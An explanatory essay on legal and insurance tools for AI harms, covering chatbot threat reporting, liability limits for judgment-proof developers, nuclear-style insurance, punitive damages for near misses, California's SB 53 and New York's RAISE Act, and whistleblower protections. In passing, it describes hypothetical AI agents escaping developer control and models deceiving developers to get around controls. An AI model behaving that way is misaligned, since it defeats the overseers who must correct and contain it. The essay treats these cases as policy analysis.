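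Now suppose people read the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police, and they wrongly dismiss 10% of the real planners. The result depends mostly on how many false alerts they dismiss.

| Who checks the alerts | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reviewers who dismiss 99% of false alerts | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
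| Reviewers who dismiss 99.9% of false alerts | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

Suppose also that each planner would otherwise kill one person, and that a police visit would stop a third of them. Sending officers to everyone the detector flags would save 33 lives but require a million visits, or about 30,000 for each life saved. If 1 visit in 50,000 led to a death, the visits would also kill 20 people. With the better reviewers, the police would save about 30 lives with 1,100 visits, or 37 for each life. In this example, human review saves three fewer lives but avoids nearly all of the harm from false alarms.

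It is also affordable. At ten minutes each, a million reviews take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for some 93 people. Accuracy is harder to achieve. Each reviewer would read nearly 11,000 conversations a year and meet about one real planner, and people looking for something they almost never see tend to start missing it. The reviewers would also be reading the same ambiguous text that caused the software's false alerts. A crime novelist or an angry teenager who intends no harm can look worse on the page than a real planner who is careful about what he types. Expecting reviewers to dismiss 99.9% of the false alerts is therefore probably optimistic, and asking them to dismiss more would make them miss more planners.

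Review would also intrude on the privacy of a million innocent people, because a stranger would read some of their most private conversations. Two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Having a stranger read a conversation does far less damage than a police visit, but users should at least know that it can happen. A firm could show reviewers only the flagged passages, hide the user's name until they decide that the danger is serious, and use only its own trained staff.

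Openness about reporting may also lead some people to hide their plans, as Clark feared patients would. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. That effect seems too large given the number of killers who are in therapy, and states with such laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. But the concern is reasonable for chatbots too. If half the people planning violence stopped confiding in ChatGPT, the detector would catch about 50 of them and still flag a million other people. Some users with violent thoughts but no plan would also lose a place to talk about them, though how much talking helps depends on the chatbot's replies.

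### Reports that have already passed review

These numbers justify OpenAI in not reporting every flag, but they are a much weaker defense of its decision on Van Rootselaar's account, which staff had already reviewed. Out of a million alerts, it was one of the few that had worried trained staff, and a dozen of them had discussed it.

OpenAI refers users to the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the policy quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, the law firm that represents the families. The company has also said that reporting too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. That is a good reason to send a specialist or telephone the family first, but it isn't a strong reason to do nothing when the alternative may be a shooting.

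The imminence requirement is the weakest part of the policy. It suits a call to the emergency services, but somebody who prepares for months may not pose an imminent risk until the last day, when it may be too late to find them. Poddar carried out his threat about two months after making it, and the duty in *Tarasoff* depends on whether the danger is serious, not whether it is immediate. A firm could set one threshold for an emergency call and a lower one for a written report that police or a threat-assessment team would read within a few days.

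Police can also combine a report with facts the company doesn't have. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. Suppose a reviewed user has a 1 in 100 chance of planning an attack, and something in police files is 20 times as common among people planning attacks as among other people. Finding it raises the chance to about 1 in 6. Mental illness alone would rarely be that informative, because most people who are mentally ill never attack anyone, but access to guns combined with earlier threats might be. Checking records is also much less frightening than a visit, though the police should not keep the names of people they clear.

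Banning the account had little protective value by itself. It stopped one set of conversations, but it also ended whatever OpenAI could see of her activity until she opened another account. People who return under new details are hard to catch, so the company may not be to blame for missing her. But that difficulty was foreseeable, and it is a reason not to rely on a ban when the worry is what a person may do offline.

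Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that incidents like this show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A reporting law would take the decision away from people with an interest in avoiding bad publicity. But if it punished only failures to report, it could also swamp the police, because the safest choice for a firm would be to send all 10,000 cases that its weaker reviewers had let through. Karrh raised a similar worry about reports to EPA. A better law would require a report only after trained review, protect firms that make an honest mistake in reporting or not reporting, and give staff who disagree with a decision not to report a lawful way to go to the authorities themselves. It could also require each firm to publish how many users it reported and how many of those reports the police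 thought worth pursuing. If the police thought nearly all of them worth pursuing, the firm would probably be reporting too few.

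## Catastrophes that no developer could pay for

OpenAI can probably pay the Raines or the Tumbler Ridge families if they win in court, but no developer could pay if its product killed a million people. At $10 million for each death, the damages would be $10 trillion, more than any company is worth. The developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. If a developer worth $100 billion handed over everything, each family would get $100,000, which is a hundredth of its loss, though far more than most families got after Bhopal.

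Limited assets also give a firm less reason to be careful. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing that $10 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the firm can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would save society an expected $100 billion and the firm only $1 billion. A firm that cared only about money would therefore release without it.

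The firm would also gain nothing by making the catastrophe smaller. Cutting the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save society an expected $90 billion, but the firm would go bankrupt either way. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this better than strict liability, because a firm that has taken reasonable care may escape paying. In one of his examples, a firm with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns of the table add the cost of the measures to the expected loss, assuming the firm always has to pay what it can.

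| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the firm | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the firm chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones would be best for society. Under negligence, the firm will adopt the advanced measures if the court treats them as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and no damages instead of an expected $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive measures, the firm will adopt only the basic ones, because meeting that standard would cost $200 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive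 measures, but on these figures the incentive is too small, because the threat of damages can't make a firm spend more than it expects to lose.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that inability to pay is the main problem with AI developers. Trout argues that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI might if its investors stayed calm. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because the race for market share and their own optimism influence them more. That is plausible, but a $10 trillion loss would bankrupt any of these companies. And if optimism is the problem, the threat of damages won't do much to deter even a firm that can pay.

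### How nuclear power shares the cost

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s. It wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and the general view was that they would need a limit on their liability, so it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says that a reactor's owner must take on all liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the designer or a supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* adds that the scheme covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. Workers at the plant generally claim workers' compensation instead.

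| Part of the bill | Who pays | Most they pay |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for the first layer, which provides $500 million of cover. Owners pay for the second layer only if there is an accident, and then at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

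No accident has used up the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced money to families who had left their homes, and paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If an accident involving three American reactors did that much damage, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $42 billion or more. The Act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

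Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because owners don't pay the full expected cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on getting money quickly. Both are right, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping a firm's liability does not limit the harm.

Price-Anderson has a mixed effect on safety. An owner whose single reactor causes an accident pays only about 1% of the second layer, the same share as an owner with a spotless record. This gives owners less reason to be careful, although they would also lose the reactor. But sharing the bill gives owners a reason to watch each other. Since Three Mile Island, the operators have run an institute that inspects their plants, partly because a bad accident at one would hurt them all. Operators also need a federal licence and must follow federal safety rules, so Price-Anderson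 is only part of how the United States controls the danger.

### Insurance for AI developers

Several writers want a similar scheme for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private companies bear the first losses and the government bears the excess. That would go further than Price-Anderson, under which Congress has promised only to consider paying more. In return for covering the excess, the government could demand better security, more openness and contributions from developers.

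Trout would make developers' liability "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophes that mainly harm people other than their customers. A developer would pay without proof of fault, but only up to a limit, and victims couldn't sue anyone else, such as a chip maker. Trout first proposed this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). In the 2025 article, Trout adds that a few leading developers should each have to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance from insurers they don't own, with no exclusions for biological weapons or the failure of power grids.

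Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and talked to other insurers about the price of cover. They might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a price of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At 6%, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million, many times what a nuclear site pays for a larger amount. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover if the developers didn't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and refuse to cover a firm that lacked particular safeguards.

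Two billion dollars is 0.02% of $10 trillion, so this insurance would do almost nothing to compensate the victims of the worst catastrophes. Its main benefit would be to give someone outside the race between developers a reason to inspect them. But if the insurer can lose at most $2 billion, a 1% chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The proposal works best if the measures that prevent a $2 billion accident also make a $10 trillion one less likely, which Trout expects to be true to some extent.

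Pricing is another difficulty. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers can tell how risky each developer is, since there are almost no past claims. Trout replies that a regulator would struggle too, and that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident. It is usually much harder to tell whether a model was decisive in a cyberattack than whether a reactor has melted down.

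In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government insure what private insurers won't, charge developers according to the risk, and spend the fees on safety research. In the first example, the charge would be about $100 billion, so the firm would buy the $20 billion precaution or give up the release. But if officials put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the charge would be $10 billion, and the firm would pay it and skip the precaution. The scheme therefore depends on estimating the chance of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

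### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He would therefore have courts make developers pay before such a disaster, by adding punitive damages when they cause a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse.

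Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage before anyone stops it, and that one such escape in 1,000 would cost $10 trillion. The court would add a thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, to the award as punitive damages. A release with a 1% chance of catastrophe would lead to about ten such escapes, costing the firm around $100 billion in punitive damages. The firm would therefore save money by taking the $20 billion precaution.

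This method doesn't work if near misses are rare. If one escape in ten would be catastrophic, the right sum is $1 trillion, which the firm can't pay. For the method to work on a firm worth $100 billion, there have to be at least 100 near misses for every catastrophe. Weil accepts a limit of this kind in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, saying that the method deters only large disasters that are associated with more likely small ones. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, the courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

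American courts might not allow such awards. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 1,000 times as large. Trout also objects that courts would find it hard to tell which small harms signal a large risk. And a firm that expects to pay $10 billion for each escape has a strong reason to hide escapes, so the method would need a strict duty to report incidents.

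### Checking before release

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Weil prefers strict liability because negligence depends on whether a firm failed to take a reasonable precaution. If no precaution could have made the model safe, the firm may not have been negligent.

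Ramakrishnan answers that a firm can be careless just by releasing a product. Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury would have little sympathy for a developer who said that nobody could have made its dangerous model safe.

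Even so, he no longer thinks liability should be the main protection. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that liability was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that developers urgently needed outside supervision before they caused harm.

Liability can discourage firms from investigating danger, and it can even affect how they release a model. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of what each user does. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, criminals can misuse it more easily, but their victims will find it harder to prove which model the criminals used, so the developer may be safer from lawsuits.

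A firm facing ruin may also gamble. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects to owe $150 billion for a disaster it has already caused. Its shareholders will probably be left with nothing, so they might favor another reckless release with a small chance of earning $200 billion.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a firm that failed to look for the harm or report it. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the firm had not hired independent investigators. A director's savings would cover little of the victims' losses, but the threat of losing that money could still change how she voted. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough without outside supervision.

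In the first example, a regulator could order the firm to take the $20 billion precaution, whatever the firm was worth. But regulators need information before they can do much else. This one would need to know that the precaution worked, and most of the people who could judge that are employed by the developers. An order to buy the wrong precaution would waste $20 billion and leave the danger in place.

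### What California and New York require

California and New York have passed laws that mainly deal with information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar.

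The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Revenue above which extra duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
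| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Yes, for safety staff | No section of its own |

In California, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish the results of their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)).

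They must also assess the risks of models they use only inside the company, which matters because a model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it. But they send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency agency, which keeps them confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. There are good security reasons for this, but the public must then rely on the agency to act, as DuPont's neighbours had to rely on EPA. New York's law also covers unreleased models, since it applies to models developed or operating in the state.

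Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out which incidents a developer must report. A developer has to report the theft of a model, or losing control of one, only if someone dies or is injured. Legislators narrowed these categories before passing the bill, so developers don't have to report many of the near misses that would be most useful to know about. But if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the developer has to report it even if nobody is hurt.

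Neither law would make the firm in the first example spend $20 billion on the precaution. The firm could write a weak plan and follow it, and even if it broke the law, a $1 million penalty is only 1/20,000 of that cost. The laws are more useful as a source of evidence that a developer foresaw a danger.

Congress has considered going further. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. The power to block a release is close to what Ramakrishnan wants. But unless the federal law also protected staff and required incident reports, the public could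 lose some of the protection that California law provides.

### Bills that change who pays

In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, which OpenAI later supported. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes *Wired*'s account of it. The bill would protect developers from liability when their models contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would lose this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety plans, but not if it had only been careless.

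Liability would therefore disappear just as the harm became very large. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people who each lost $10 million, the developer could owe them $990 million, but it could owe nothing if the model injured one more person. Limiting liability can encourage useful investment, as Congress hoped it would for nuclear power. But reactor owners have to carry insurance and give up most of their defences in return, and victims of a nuclear accident would have about $16 billion to draw on. SB 3444 would not provide a fund for the victims of a careless developer.

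Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans, set up a system for reporting incidents, and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

Most recent proposals in Washington would increase liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such bills could do a good deal for victims of ordinary accidents and attacks, but they can't make a firm pay more than it has.

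### Staff who raise the alarm

A developer's employees may be the only people who know about a danger while there is still time to prevent it, but they have a lot to lose by reporting it. If an engineer would give up $2 million in pay and shares by reporting a problem, and her report would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, the public would gain an expected $1 billion. That is 500 times what she would lose, but she would bear the whole loss herself. Protecting her job would benefit her, but it would mainly benefit people outside the company, and unlike giving her a place in a bunker, it would not leave anyone else less protected.

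In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts that barred criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. Journalists had recently revealed that OpenAI, in its exit agreements, threatened to take away former employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

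SB 53 gives staff part of what the letter asked for. It protects those who tell their superiors or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the firm hasn't broken any law. Large developers must let them raise such concerns anonymously inside the company, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover lawyers' fees, according to the summary on Plural Policy.

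But California's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a stolen model must rely on more general laws. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although outside testers are among the people most likely to find a problem. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and many contractors, so workers in New York may be better protected in this respect than those in California.

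Firms can reasonably worry about false alarms and leaked secrets. The details of a model's weaknesses could help a criminal, which is a good reason to send reports to officials who can keep them confidential. But that risk doesn't justify punishing someone for an honest mistake, since a rule that protected only people who turned out to be right would silence anyone who was unsure. A ban on retaliation also can't remove every pressure on staff. An engineer whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares may still lose money by reporting a problem.

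### Suing before anyone is hurt

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can't claim damages before it injures her, but she could ask a court to stop the AI's release. Executives at leading AI companies have said that the technology could threaten humanity, but Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about such suits.

A person who sued an AI developer in an American federal court before any harm occurred would have to show that the harm was imminent or that there was a substantial risk of it. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because they feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear did not entitle anyone to sue. The person suing an AI developer would have better evidence than the two men had, because she could quote the developer's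 own warnings.

Courts can sometimes hear a lawsuit over a very small risk. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge an EPA decision that gave each of the group's members roughly a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. Scientists had a method for calculating that risk, but they have no agreed method for calculating the chance that an unreleased model will cause a catastrophe, so a judge would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ a thousandfold.

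People who have already been exposed to a danger have a better chance of winning money before it harms them. DuPont's neighbours won money for medical monitoring before many of them had fallen ill. A model still inside a laboratory may not have exposed anyone to danger.

A state could act sooner by enforcing a specific duty. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or follow a safety plan, without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. A strong reason to write precise safety duties into law is that a judge can decide whether a firm ran a promised test much more easily than whether its model will kill people.

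India's courts are more open to suits filed before harm occurs, since they let citizens sue on the public's behalf over threats to life. The lawyer M. C. Mehta had asked the Supreme Court to close Shriram's plant in Delhi, and the case was still undecided when the plant leaked oleum in December 1985.
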